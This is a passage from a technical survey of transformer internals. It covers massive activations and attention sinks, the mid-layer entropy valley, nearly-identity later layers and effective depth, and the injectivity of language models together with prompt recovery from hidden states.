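There is less reason to expect this kind of merging in the intermediate layers of a transformer than in those of an image classifier, where the representation serves only to predict the class. In a transformer, the attention blocks of later tokens also use each token's intermediate representation, so it may have to carry information that its own next-token prediction does not need. For example, if two contexts both lead to "Paris" but one is about a city and the other about a character in Homer, the difference affects the rest of the text. Later tokens do not use the final layer's output, so it does not need to carry this extra information.

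## Low rank caused by a few very large activations

In the middle layers of many language models, the measured entropy of the tokens falls steeply and later recovers. Skean and colleagues reported this compression valley in Pythia, which reads text from left to right. The valley deepened during training and was deeper in larger models. BERT, where every token can attend to every other, showed very little compression. Skean and colleagues suggested that models trained to predict the next token filter out non-local detail in their middle layers; later work traces most of the valley to one token.

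### How one token's vector becomes so long

Massive activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than other activations and usually occur on the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add extreme values to a few coordinates of the token's vector, and the skip connections carry these values through the middle layers. Near the output, other blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, the extreme values appear at block 4 and disappear at block 62.

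Position matters much more than meaning. In each of seven models, at least 98.4 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. Under a causal mask the first token attends only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the text contains. In Llama 2 7B, this map turns the token towards a direction $s$ that a later feedforward block amplifies. For an affected coordinate $k$, the block's output is roughly

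$$F_k(h)\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda_k$ is very large. Full stops and line breaks can go the same way, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

The resulting vector contains little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the vector kept nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. The model's performance still depends on it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which setting massive activations to zero badly damaged performance, while replacing them with their average value made almost no difference.

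Massive activations usually occur with attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their content. Before each attention block, normalisation shrinks the first token's vector to an ordinary length but leaves it concentrated on the same few coordinates. Its key is therefore almost constant, and in many heads the other tokens' queries match this key better than any other. Shi and colleagues found that the sinks begin in the layer after the massive activations appear.

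### Why one long vector lowers the rank

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argued in October 2025 that massive activations produce both the sinks and the compression valley. For the valley they have a proof. Let $x_0$ be the first token's vector and $\theta_i$ the angle between it and token $i$, and define

$$M=\lVert x_0\rVert^2,\qquad R=\sum_{i\ne0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2,\qquad \alpha=\frac1R\sum_{i\ne0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i .$$

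The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the other tokens lies along the first token's direction. The theorem is that the largest singular value of the token matrix $X$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R .$$

The largest value of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ over unit vectors $v$ is $\sigma_1^2$, and $v=x_0/\lVert x_0\rVert$ gives $M+\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M+\alpha R$.

The total squared length of all tokens is $M+R$. With $c=M/R$, the share $p_1$ held by the top direction, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the anisotropy, therefore obeys

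$$p_1\ge p=\frac{c+\alpha}{c+1},$$

and for a matrix of rank $r$ the entropy obeys

$$H\le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1).$$

The right-hand side is the entropy when the top direction holds a share $p$ and the other $r-1$ directions divide the rest equally. As the first token's activation vector grows longer, $p$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero.

Suppose a text has a first token of norm 100 and 99 ordinary tokens of norm 1, and all 100 are at right angles to one another. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=99$ and $\alpha=0$. The top direction holds $10000/10099$, or 99.0 per cent, of the squared length, and the entropy is 0.10 nats. Without the first token, the entropy is $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 nats.

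| Tokens included | Entropy (nats) | Effective rank $e^H$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| All 100, mean subtracted | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 99 ordinary tokens | 4.60 | 99 |
| 99 ordinary tokens, mean subtracted | 4.58 | 98 |

The ordinary tokens have not moved closer together. The distance between any two of them is $\sqrt2$ in every row of the table, and the average cosine of the uncentred tokens is zero with or without the first token. Subtracting the mean does not help unless the first token is removed, because the mean contains only a hundredth of that token's vector.

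In real models the ordinary tokens are not at right angles to the first token. *OrthoRank* (2025) measured the angles in Llama models and reports that ordinary tokens turn towards the sink token with depth but show no consistent trend towards an ordinary token at position 50. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that $\alpha R$ stayed small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so the length of the first token accounts for most of the effect.

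A first-token vector with a very large norm can also make different texts look alike. If a second text has the same first-token vector and 99 new token vectors at right angles to every vector in the first text, the cosine between the two texts' average vectors is again $10000/10099$, or 0.99. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran into this problem in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. When the averages included the first position, almost any two words had a cosine near 1.000, even when paired at random.

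### The evidence from trained models

The theorem guarantees that a first token with a large enough norm lowers the entropy. To test whether this happens in trained models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Changes in the first token's norm from one layer to the next had a correlation of $-0.9\pm0.18$ with changes in entropy. The correlation with the share of heads that had a sink was weaker, at $0.58\pm0.25$. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed a similar pattern, but were tested on a single prompt.

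In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the bound, so other causes could explain little of the compression. Skean and colleagues found that entropy fell sharply only after a skip connection had added a block's output to the residual stream, with mild compression before that. This is consistent with massive activations being the cause, because they are in the residual stream, while the normalised inputs have similar lengths and the middle blocks add little to the affected coordinates.

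Gemma 7B reaches the same state differently. Its first token has a large norm from the start, and the norms of the other tokens shrink, which also raises $c$. The pattern also appears in Evo, a model trained on DNA. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) found that a few tokens began to dominate the norms at layer 11, where the effective rank also fell and the first-token sink grew stronger.

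The main causal evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a network. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feedforward block adds to the first token. That token's norm then stayed at no more than twice the norm of the other tokens. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02, and the share of attention heads with a sink, normally between 0.85 and 1, fell to zero. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations over several layers, and the compression disappeared only when the ablation covered all of those layers.

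The size of the recovery is unclear because the text gives the entropy in bits, while the plots label it "normalized entropy". An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only 1.4 directions, which is still close to collapse. If 0.5 means half the maximum entropy, a prompt of 100 tokens would occupy 10 directions.

The ablation also deletes the block's whole output for that token, including any ordinary content. A narrower test in Pythia 410M capped only the extreme values. Lower caps raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, though less predictably. In some models, sinks remained after the entropy recovered. The evidence that massive activations cause the valley is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they cause every sink.

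### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues built a broader theory on these results, in which a language model works in three phases:

1. Mix (roughly the first 20 per cent of layers): attention is spread widely, and tokens gather information from their context.
2. Compress (20 to 85 per cent): massive activations appear, entropy falls and many heads attend mainly to the first token.
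3. Refine (the last 15 per cent): the norms become more equal, and heads attend to specific positions, such as the current or previous token.

They propose that the sinks protect the model from over-mixing, the repeated averaging that causes rank collapse in networks of pure attention. The first token's value vector is close to zero in these heads, so a head that attends almost entirely to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. The attention patterns fit this idea, since the score for how widely tokens spread their attention fell from above 0.7 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers.

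But the ablations do not show that tokens would merge without sinks. The altered LLaMA3 8B had no sinks at any depth, yet its entropy was higher than normal. Complete convergence would have brought the entropy to zero, though the tokens could still have become somewhat less distinct. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) also found that not all sinks work as an off switch. In small controlled tasks, some sinks had values near zero, but others sent substantial content to the tokens that attended to them.

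The word "compress" is also an interpretation, because the theorem applies to the whole matrix and does not imply that ordinary tokens lose information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link the low entropy to good text embeddings from middle layers, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports weak embeddings near the entropy minimum and better ones in later layers.

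### Rival explanations from 2026

Sun and colleagues dispute that sinks need massive activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

| Change | Share of heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
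| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Attention output multiplied by a learned gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

Replacing the normalisation made the largest activation 25 times smaller but produced more sinks. Training only on predictions with a long context made the activations far larger and left few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that large activations and sinks usually appear together because of pre-norm, and that a sink is a makeshift gate, which a model stops using when it has a real one. These ablations did not measure entropy, but the theorem implies that the entropy valley should depend on the size of the activations relative to those of other tokens, whether or not there are sinks.

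The two sets of experiments are compatible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues altered already trained models, which had learned to produce sinks from massive activations, while Sun and colleagues trained new models, which could learn to produce sinks another way. Even in an already trained model, sinks may depend only partly on massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the massive activations from LLaMA-3.2-1B lowered the average attention to the first token from 0.89 to about 0.46.

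*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes the opposite causal order, in which attention sinks lead to massive activations. When many tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all pass back through it and add up, especially along the path through its value vector. Normalisation shrinks the gradient of a long vector, so massive activations could arise during training because they limit this gradient. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradient on the value path suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. The same paper objects that this explanation sets only a minimum size for massive activations, so it cannot explain why they peak and then decline during training.

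Fahradyan and colleagues propose that massive activations make a network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They argue that a very large coordinate moves a representation away from the points where ReLU units switch on or off. This would not depend on attention, and they found massive activations in networks without it, including a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack from 59 to 2 per cent, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57. Zeroing the four largest also lowered ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 per cent, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model.

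### Older reports of anisotropy

Researchers had noticed dominant directions long before they described the compression valley. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found that word vectors in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 were anisotropic, meaning that they favoured some directions over others. Even the vectors of randomly chosen words tended to have positive cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues credit Timkey and van Schijndel, writing in 2021, with being the first to identify feature dimensions with extremely large activations in GPT-2.

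The share of the anisotropy that a few tokens or dimensions explain depends on the measure. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, one token accounts for nearly all of $p_1$, since $\sigma_1^2$ was almost equal to that token's squared norm. A high average cosine must have another cause, because the first of 100 tokens takes part in only 2 per cent of the pairs and cannot raise the average much.

A large coordinate that all tokens share can produce a high average cosine between them, as in the earlier example, where four tokens had an average cosine of 0.96. Finding out how much of the cosine in GPT-2 or BERT comes from such coordinates would require a calculation for each layer.

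A few large dimensions may also distort comparisons between models. Cárdenas Piepereit compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 and found a CKA of about 0.81 when both models were untrained, but at most 0.015 when both were trained. A measure based on which inputs are nearest neighbours was instead higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. He attributes the reversal to a few very large dimensions but did not test this by removing them.

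### Measuring rank with and without the outliers

Researchers should therefore measure a transformer layer's rank or entropy on all tokens, on the non-outlier tokens, and on the non-outlier tokens after subtracting their mean. Identifying outliers by their norm is safer than using position alone, because punctuation tokens can also have massive activations.

If the rank rises sharply when the outliers are removed, a few long vectors caused the low value. If it rises only after the mean is subtracted as well, the tokens share a large common component but still differ in many directions. If it stays low in all three versions, the remaining differences between tokens lie in few directions.

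Removing outliers does not always remove the dip in effective dimension across layers. The erratum to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that excluding the start and end tokens, whose vectors are unusually long, raised the effective dimension, but that the dimension still grew and shrank with depth.

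## Layers that barely change the representation

The collapses described so far make the representations of different inputs or tokens similar. A text can also have nearly the same representation at two consecutive layers, such as layers 40 and 41. A layer that returned its input unchanged would preserve every distinction between inputs but add no new features. The later layers of many language models behave more like this than like the tunnel in an image classifier, which merges inputs of the same class.

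### Why later pre-norm layers have less effect

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models, which makes each block's addition relatively smaller. The block's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(x+F(\mathrm{LN}(x))\big)=I+J_F\,J_{\mathrm{LN}} .$$

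The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, and $J_F$ and $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ are the Jacobians of the block and the normalisation. $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ scales as $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the input vector's entries. As the residual stream grows, the layer's Jacobian therefore approaches $I$, unless the weights grow to compensate.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the residual stream has a length of about $\sqrt l$ after $l$ layers.

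| Layers so far | Length of the stream | Turn caused by the next layer | Size of $J_{\mathrm{LN}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 27° | 1/2 |
| 16 | 4 | 14° | 1/4 |
| 64 | 8 | 7° | 1/8 |

These small turns add up. The cosine between the stream after 32 layers and the stream after 64 layers is $\sqrt{32/64}=0.71$, so the second half of this network turns the representation by 45 degrees.

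How much the later layers together change the representation depends on how fast the variance of the residual stream grows. Sun and colleagues bound this growth between linear and exponential, assuming independent Gaussian weights and activations. In the exponential case, they prove that the gradient through the whole network stays below a fixed limit at any depth, and they infer that very deep layers act almost as identity maps. But in their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by roughly $1+1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This adds about $\sigma$ to the variance per layer, so the variance grows quadratically. The deviation of layer $l$ from the identity then falls only as $1/l$, and the sum of such terms has no upper limit, so a long stack of layers may not approach the identity even though single layers do.

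Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three pre-norm models, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama 2 13B, and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, the later layers mattered more than the early ones. Because BERT differs from the other models in many ways, the researchers also trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in the placement of the normalisation, and found the same contrast.

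In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) disagree that the growth is a defect. In 16 pretrained models, the learned normalisation scale grew and rotated with depth in a way that encodes each layer's position.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B with ten school mathematics problems. The size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, the cosine between the contribution and the stream changed from mostly negative to positive. They interpret this sign change as a shift from erasing features to strengthening existing ones.

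They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer,

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta_l-\bar\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_l\rVert},$$

where $\bar\Delta_l$ is the contribution after the skip. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions far more than skipping one in the second half. Yet the layers in the second half were about as important for the model's output at the current token. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on the tokens that followed, most of the second half had almost no effect. The later layers therefore seem to finish the prediction for one token, without producing results that other tokens use.

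Results from the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate representation, support this interpretation. The lens's predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the other measures changed.

If the later layers combined intermediate results, harder problems should make more use of them. To test this, Csordás and colleagues defined a depth score,

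$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. They also fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. The fitting error depends mostly on the largest directions, however, so the maps could miss new features that take up little of the stream.

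The fixed depth may not be inherent to transformers. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested pretrained models on puzzles about family relationships and found limited evidence that they use more layers for longer chains, with clearer evidence after fine-tuning on the task.

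### Counting effective layers

Later studies tried to count how many layers a model really uses. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, used three definitions of effective depth on Qwen 2.5 models:

- the layer where the cosine between contributions and stream turns positive;
- the layer where the logit lens has closed half of its largest gap to the final prediction, measured by KL divergence;
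- the first layer where more than 30 per cent of the logit lens's five likeliest tokens match the final five.

The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers, measured on school mathematics problems.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
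| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share stays about the same as models grow, and that neither harder tasks nor training on long chains of reasoning raises it. But the share depends more on the definition used than on model size. Under the two logit-lens definitions, only the last few layers count as refinement, which fits poorly with the idea that half the network is idle. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are also unstable. For one 1.5B reasoning model, the KL definition gave 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.89 on competition problems.

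Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, trained models of 12 to 32 layers and replaced each layer in turn with the linear map that best approximated it. They counted a layer as useful if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10 per cent. By this count, 12 of 12, 13 of 16, 15 of 24 and 18 of 32 layers were useful, although they also quote a score of 0.75 for the 12-layer model, which would mean 9 of 12. The threshold is high enough that a layer can fall short of it and still matter, since at the 32-layer model's perplexity of 13.5, a 10 per cent rise in loss raises perplexity by about 30 per cent. A layer can also change the representation a lot without counting as useful, if the change is linear and the replacement map can reproduce it.

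In one study, several forms of sparsity reduced the variance of the residual stream and raised the usefulness score. A model that used only some of its feedforward weights for each token scored 0.94 with a billion active parameters, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary model. Very strong weight decay reduced the variance further but lowered the score and raised the loss, so low variance alone did not ensure a high score.

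The training procedure also affects how much the later layers contribute. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models that started shallow and grew by inserting copies of their middle layers. On a synthetic reasoning task, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the accuracy of the grown models kept rising to the last layer. The best grown model solved 18.6 per cent of mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8 per cent for the ordinary one, at the same language-modelling loss. Since the final architecture was the same, pre-norm cannot fully explain why some layers contribute little. Sun and colleagues had proposed a depth-aware scaling to limit the variance, but in these experiments it made accuracy peak at an even earlier layer than in the ordinary model.

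*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to 26 protein models from seven families, some of which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the computation at other positions, and in most families this pattern was clearer in larger models. ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its structure as input, was the exception. Its predictions of the effects of mutations barely improved over the first 60 per cent of layers. In those layers, its representations of a protein's sequence and structure were very similar, so the layers may be converting the two inputs into a common form. Layers that don't improve results on one benchmark may still be preparing the representation for later layers.

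### How much similarity the skip connection guarantees

Similar layers are to be expected in any network with skip connections. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a different effective depth that depends only on similarity. Their formula reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{a,b}\mathrm{CKA}(X_a,X_b)},$$

or one divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. If all layers were unrelated, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ would equal the number of layers $L$.

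Now suppose that every layer adds something completely new, with the same covariance as the other additions and no correlation with them. The CKA between an earlier layer $a$ and a later layer $b$ is then $a/b$, because $b$ contains all that $a$ contains. Averaging over all pairs gives

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{2L}{L+1}<2 .$$

Even a network with 80 maximally different additions scores only 1.98.

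Fifteen of the 16 language models that Gahtan and colleagues tested scored 20 to 44 per cent below this reference, mostly because their layers' additions were correlated. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it when they scaled all token vectors to the same length, which limits the influence of massive activations. The comparison with random weights is more important, because training raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.1 to about 1.5 but lowered that of the smallest Qwen3.5 model from 1.4 to 1.1. A low score therefore does not show that a model has learned to leave its layers unused.

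### Why these layers are not useless

A small change to the representation can change the model's answer. Suppose the residual stream is $(100,\,-0.4)$ and the model answers "yes" if the second coordinate is positive and "no" otherwise. A layer that adds $(0,\,1)$ turns the vector by about half a degree, so the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is 0.99995, but the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

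Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured dependence between layers directly. If $g_i(x)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a stream $x$, the part of layer $j$'s contribution that depends on layer $i$ is

$$g_j\big(x+g_i(x)\big)-g_j(x).$$

They extended this definition to groups of up to six neighbouring layers, where the joint part is what the layers produce only together. In all seven models they tested, the joint part grew during training relative to what the last layer of the group adds. Deleting the joint part of three layers in Pythia 6.9B raised perplexity 809-fold, while deleting a random vector of the same length only doubled it.

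Pairs of layers with similar representations tended to depend less on each other, but similarity poorly predicted which layers could be removed with little harm. In Amber 7B, removing the pair of neighbouring layers with the highest CKA similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the pair with the lowest raised it only to 26.9.

The test task also affects which layers look dispensable. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed single layers from several models and found that losing certain layers sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, while summarisation stayed largely stable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics questions were sensitive to removals across more of the network than questions about everyday situations. A multiple-choice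 exam such as MMLU may understate the role of later layers, because the model only has to rank a few options correctly.

Layers that do much the same thing can also help by averaging out each other's errors. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* found that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests this averaging as the likely reason. It describes this use of depth as inefficient but robust. Architecture may change how models use depth. *DepthBench* (2026) reports that deep layers stayed distinct with three newer skip-connection designs but tended to become similar with the other designs it tested.

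### One feature at ten layers

For interpretability, the main consequence is that the same feature can appear at many layers although only one layer computed it. Suppose a linear probe with direction $w$ detects a feature at layer $l$. Ten layers later, the same direction gives

$$w\cdot x_{l+10}=w\cdot x_l+\sum_{k=l}^{l+9}w\cdot\Delta_k .$$

If none of the ten layers adds anything along $w$, the reading is exactly the same. Probes trained separately on these layers will probably all succeed, and sparse autoencoders may find similar directions, even if no layer after $l$ uses the feature. The feature may seem to weaken as additions in other directions increase the norm of the residual stream, although no layer has removed any of it.

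When layers barely change the representation, getting the same probe result at neighbouring layers is only weak confirmation of it. A probe that has picked up a quirk of the dataset at one layer will probably find the same quirk at the next. If ten measurements have equally large errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.95, their average is only as precise as that of $10/(1+9\times0.95)\approx1.05$ independent measurements.

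To find out where a feature arises, a researcher can study each layer's addition $\Delta_l$ separately from the accumulated stream, or remove the feature just after it first appears. If the feature then disappears from all later layers, those layers were only carrying it forward. If it returns, a later layer can compute it again from other information in the stream.

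## Whether information is lost or only harder to read

When a layer's rank falls or a probe stops working there, it is tempting to conclude that the layer has discarded information about the input. The reasoning behind this conclusion has three steps:

1. Many operations inside a transformer give the same output for different inputs.
2. A long chain of such operations therefore gives some different prompts the same representation.
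3. Low rank and failed probes in later layers are signs that this has happened.

Different prompts can keep distinct representations even though many operations in a network merge inputs. Layer normalisation removes any constant added to every entry of a vector, and attention can form the same average from different sets of tokens. But an operation that merges some inputs can keep others distinct. Squaring, for example, gives 9 for both 3 and −3, but different results for 1, 2 and 3. A language model receives only sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length, so its possible inputs are isolated points. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer almost never maps two of these points to the same representation. Low rank and failed probes are also weak evidence of merging, because both can occur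 when representations are close but distinct.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

The theorem concerns the representation of a prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next one. Two different prompts collide if their last-token representations are exactly equal, and a model without collisions is injective. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, write $r(s;\theta)$ for the last-token representation under weights $\theta$, and let

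$$h(\theta)=\lVert r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The prompts collide where $h$ is zero. With smooth activation functions such as GELU, $h$ is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, a curve in the plane has measure zero because it has no area, so a point drawn at random from a square has probability zero of landing on it.

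One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that $h$ is not zero everywhere. If the prompts have different lengths or end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off the blocks, which leaves only the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position. Otherwise, the prompts first differ at an earlier position, and one attention head can copy the token there to the end. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide still has measure zero. With probability one, then, a network with random starting weights has no collisions.

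Training could undo this only if a gradient step, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta)$, mapped a region of positive volume into the collision set. The determinant of the step's derivative, which measures how the step changes volume near a point, is also real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so the step can collapse volume only on a set of measure zero. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps with a step size below 1. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to the last-token representation at every layer and argues that it also holds for optimisers such as Adam, if the arithmetic is exact.

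### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched trained models for collisions. They compared the last-token representations of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, about 5 billion pairs. No two prompts came within the collision threshold of $10^{-6}$ at any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the last layer.

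They then selected the ten prompts with the smallest distances and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3 1B, which has a large vocabulary, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected in the original sample were nearly identical pieces of code, most differing only in the line breaks at the end. A random sample of texts contains few such pairs, so its smallest distance is a poor guide to how close two prompts can get.

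### Recovering the prompt

If no two prompts produce the same representation, someone with the model's weights could in principle recover a prompt from its representation. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that does this from the representations of all the tokens at one layer. Under a causal mask, the first token's representation depends only on that token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search for the next position. It uses the gradient of the mismatch between the candidate's vector and the observed one to choose which candidates to try first.

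SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It also recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens each from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

The theorem concerns only the last token's vector. SipIt solves an easier problem because it uses one vector per token, and the skip connections carry each token's own embedding into its vector. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so SipIt needs at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt. A plain search using only the last vector would have to cover about $10^{94}$ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

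### What a failed probe implies

Nikolaou and colleagues infer that missing information is not the reason when a probe fails. This is correct for the last token of a model that meets their assumptions, because its representation determines the whole prompt and therefore everything that follows from the prompt.

A probe sometimes fails because the information is absent rather than hard to read. In a causal model, for example, the representation of the third word of a film review cannot contain the verdict from the final sentence, so a probe for the verdict fails there.

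Even where the inference holds, it can't show that a layer has learned a feature, because the theorem applies equally to a network with random weights. If a prompt contains a long mathematical argument, an untrained network's last-token representation determines whether the argument is valid, although the network has done nothing to check it.

### Where the proof does not apply

The proof requires real-analytic activation functions, which excludes ReLU. ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so a block that uses it can give two inputs the same output, and can keep doing so after small changes to its weights. Nikolaou and colleagues found real-analytic functions in all 18 of the language models they surveyed, so this exception is minor for such models. It matters more for image classifiers such as VGG-19, which uses ReLU and has no skip connections to carry a difference past a layer that removes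 it. The theorem also covers only a finite number of training steps, while neural collapse is a limit that a classifier approaches with unlimited training.

The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Many newer models instead use relative encodings such as RoPE, which adjust the attention scores according to the distance between tokens. As Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Needs to Focus*, these encodings affect the attention weights but do not add positions to the representations. Different prompts can then have identical last-token representations. Suppose a prompt consists of the word "the" five times, with no start token. All five tokens begin with the same vector, so averaging them gives the same result whatever the attention weights. Six repetitions therefore produce exactly the same last-token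 representation as five, at every layer and for any model weights. A start token makes the two representations differ, because its share of the average depends on how many words follow it.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates per token, and at 16 bits each they can form at most $2^{65{,}536}$ different vectors. Specifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible last-token vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. Nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so this count is no reason to expect two ordinary texts to share a vector.

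### Distinct but very close

Two representations can differ and still be too close to tell apart in practice. von Strauss measures this with the margin,

$$m=\min_{s\ne s'}\lVert r(s)-r(s')\rVert ,$$

the smallest distance between any two prompts in a set. Errors smaller than $m/2$ can never merge two prompts. Larger errors can, by moving the closest pair to the point halfway between them.

Nikolaou and colleagues found that these distances grew with depth and concluded that deeper blocks sharpen the distinctions between prompts. But the vectors in the residual stream also get longer with depth, which can increase all distances without changing the normalised copies that the blocks take as input. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the vectors, most of the growth disappeared and the values stayed roughly level across layers. He used the closest 1 per cent of nearest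 neighbours instead of the single closest pair, so the minimum itself could behave differently. Some of the early growth may also be real, because two prompts that end in the same word still share most of their last-token vector after one layer, and later attention blocks can add more of the context that differs between them.

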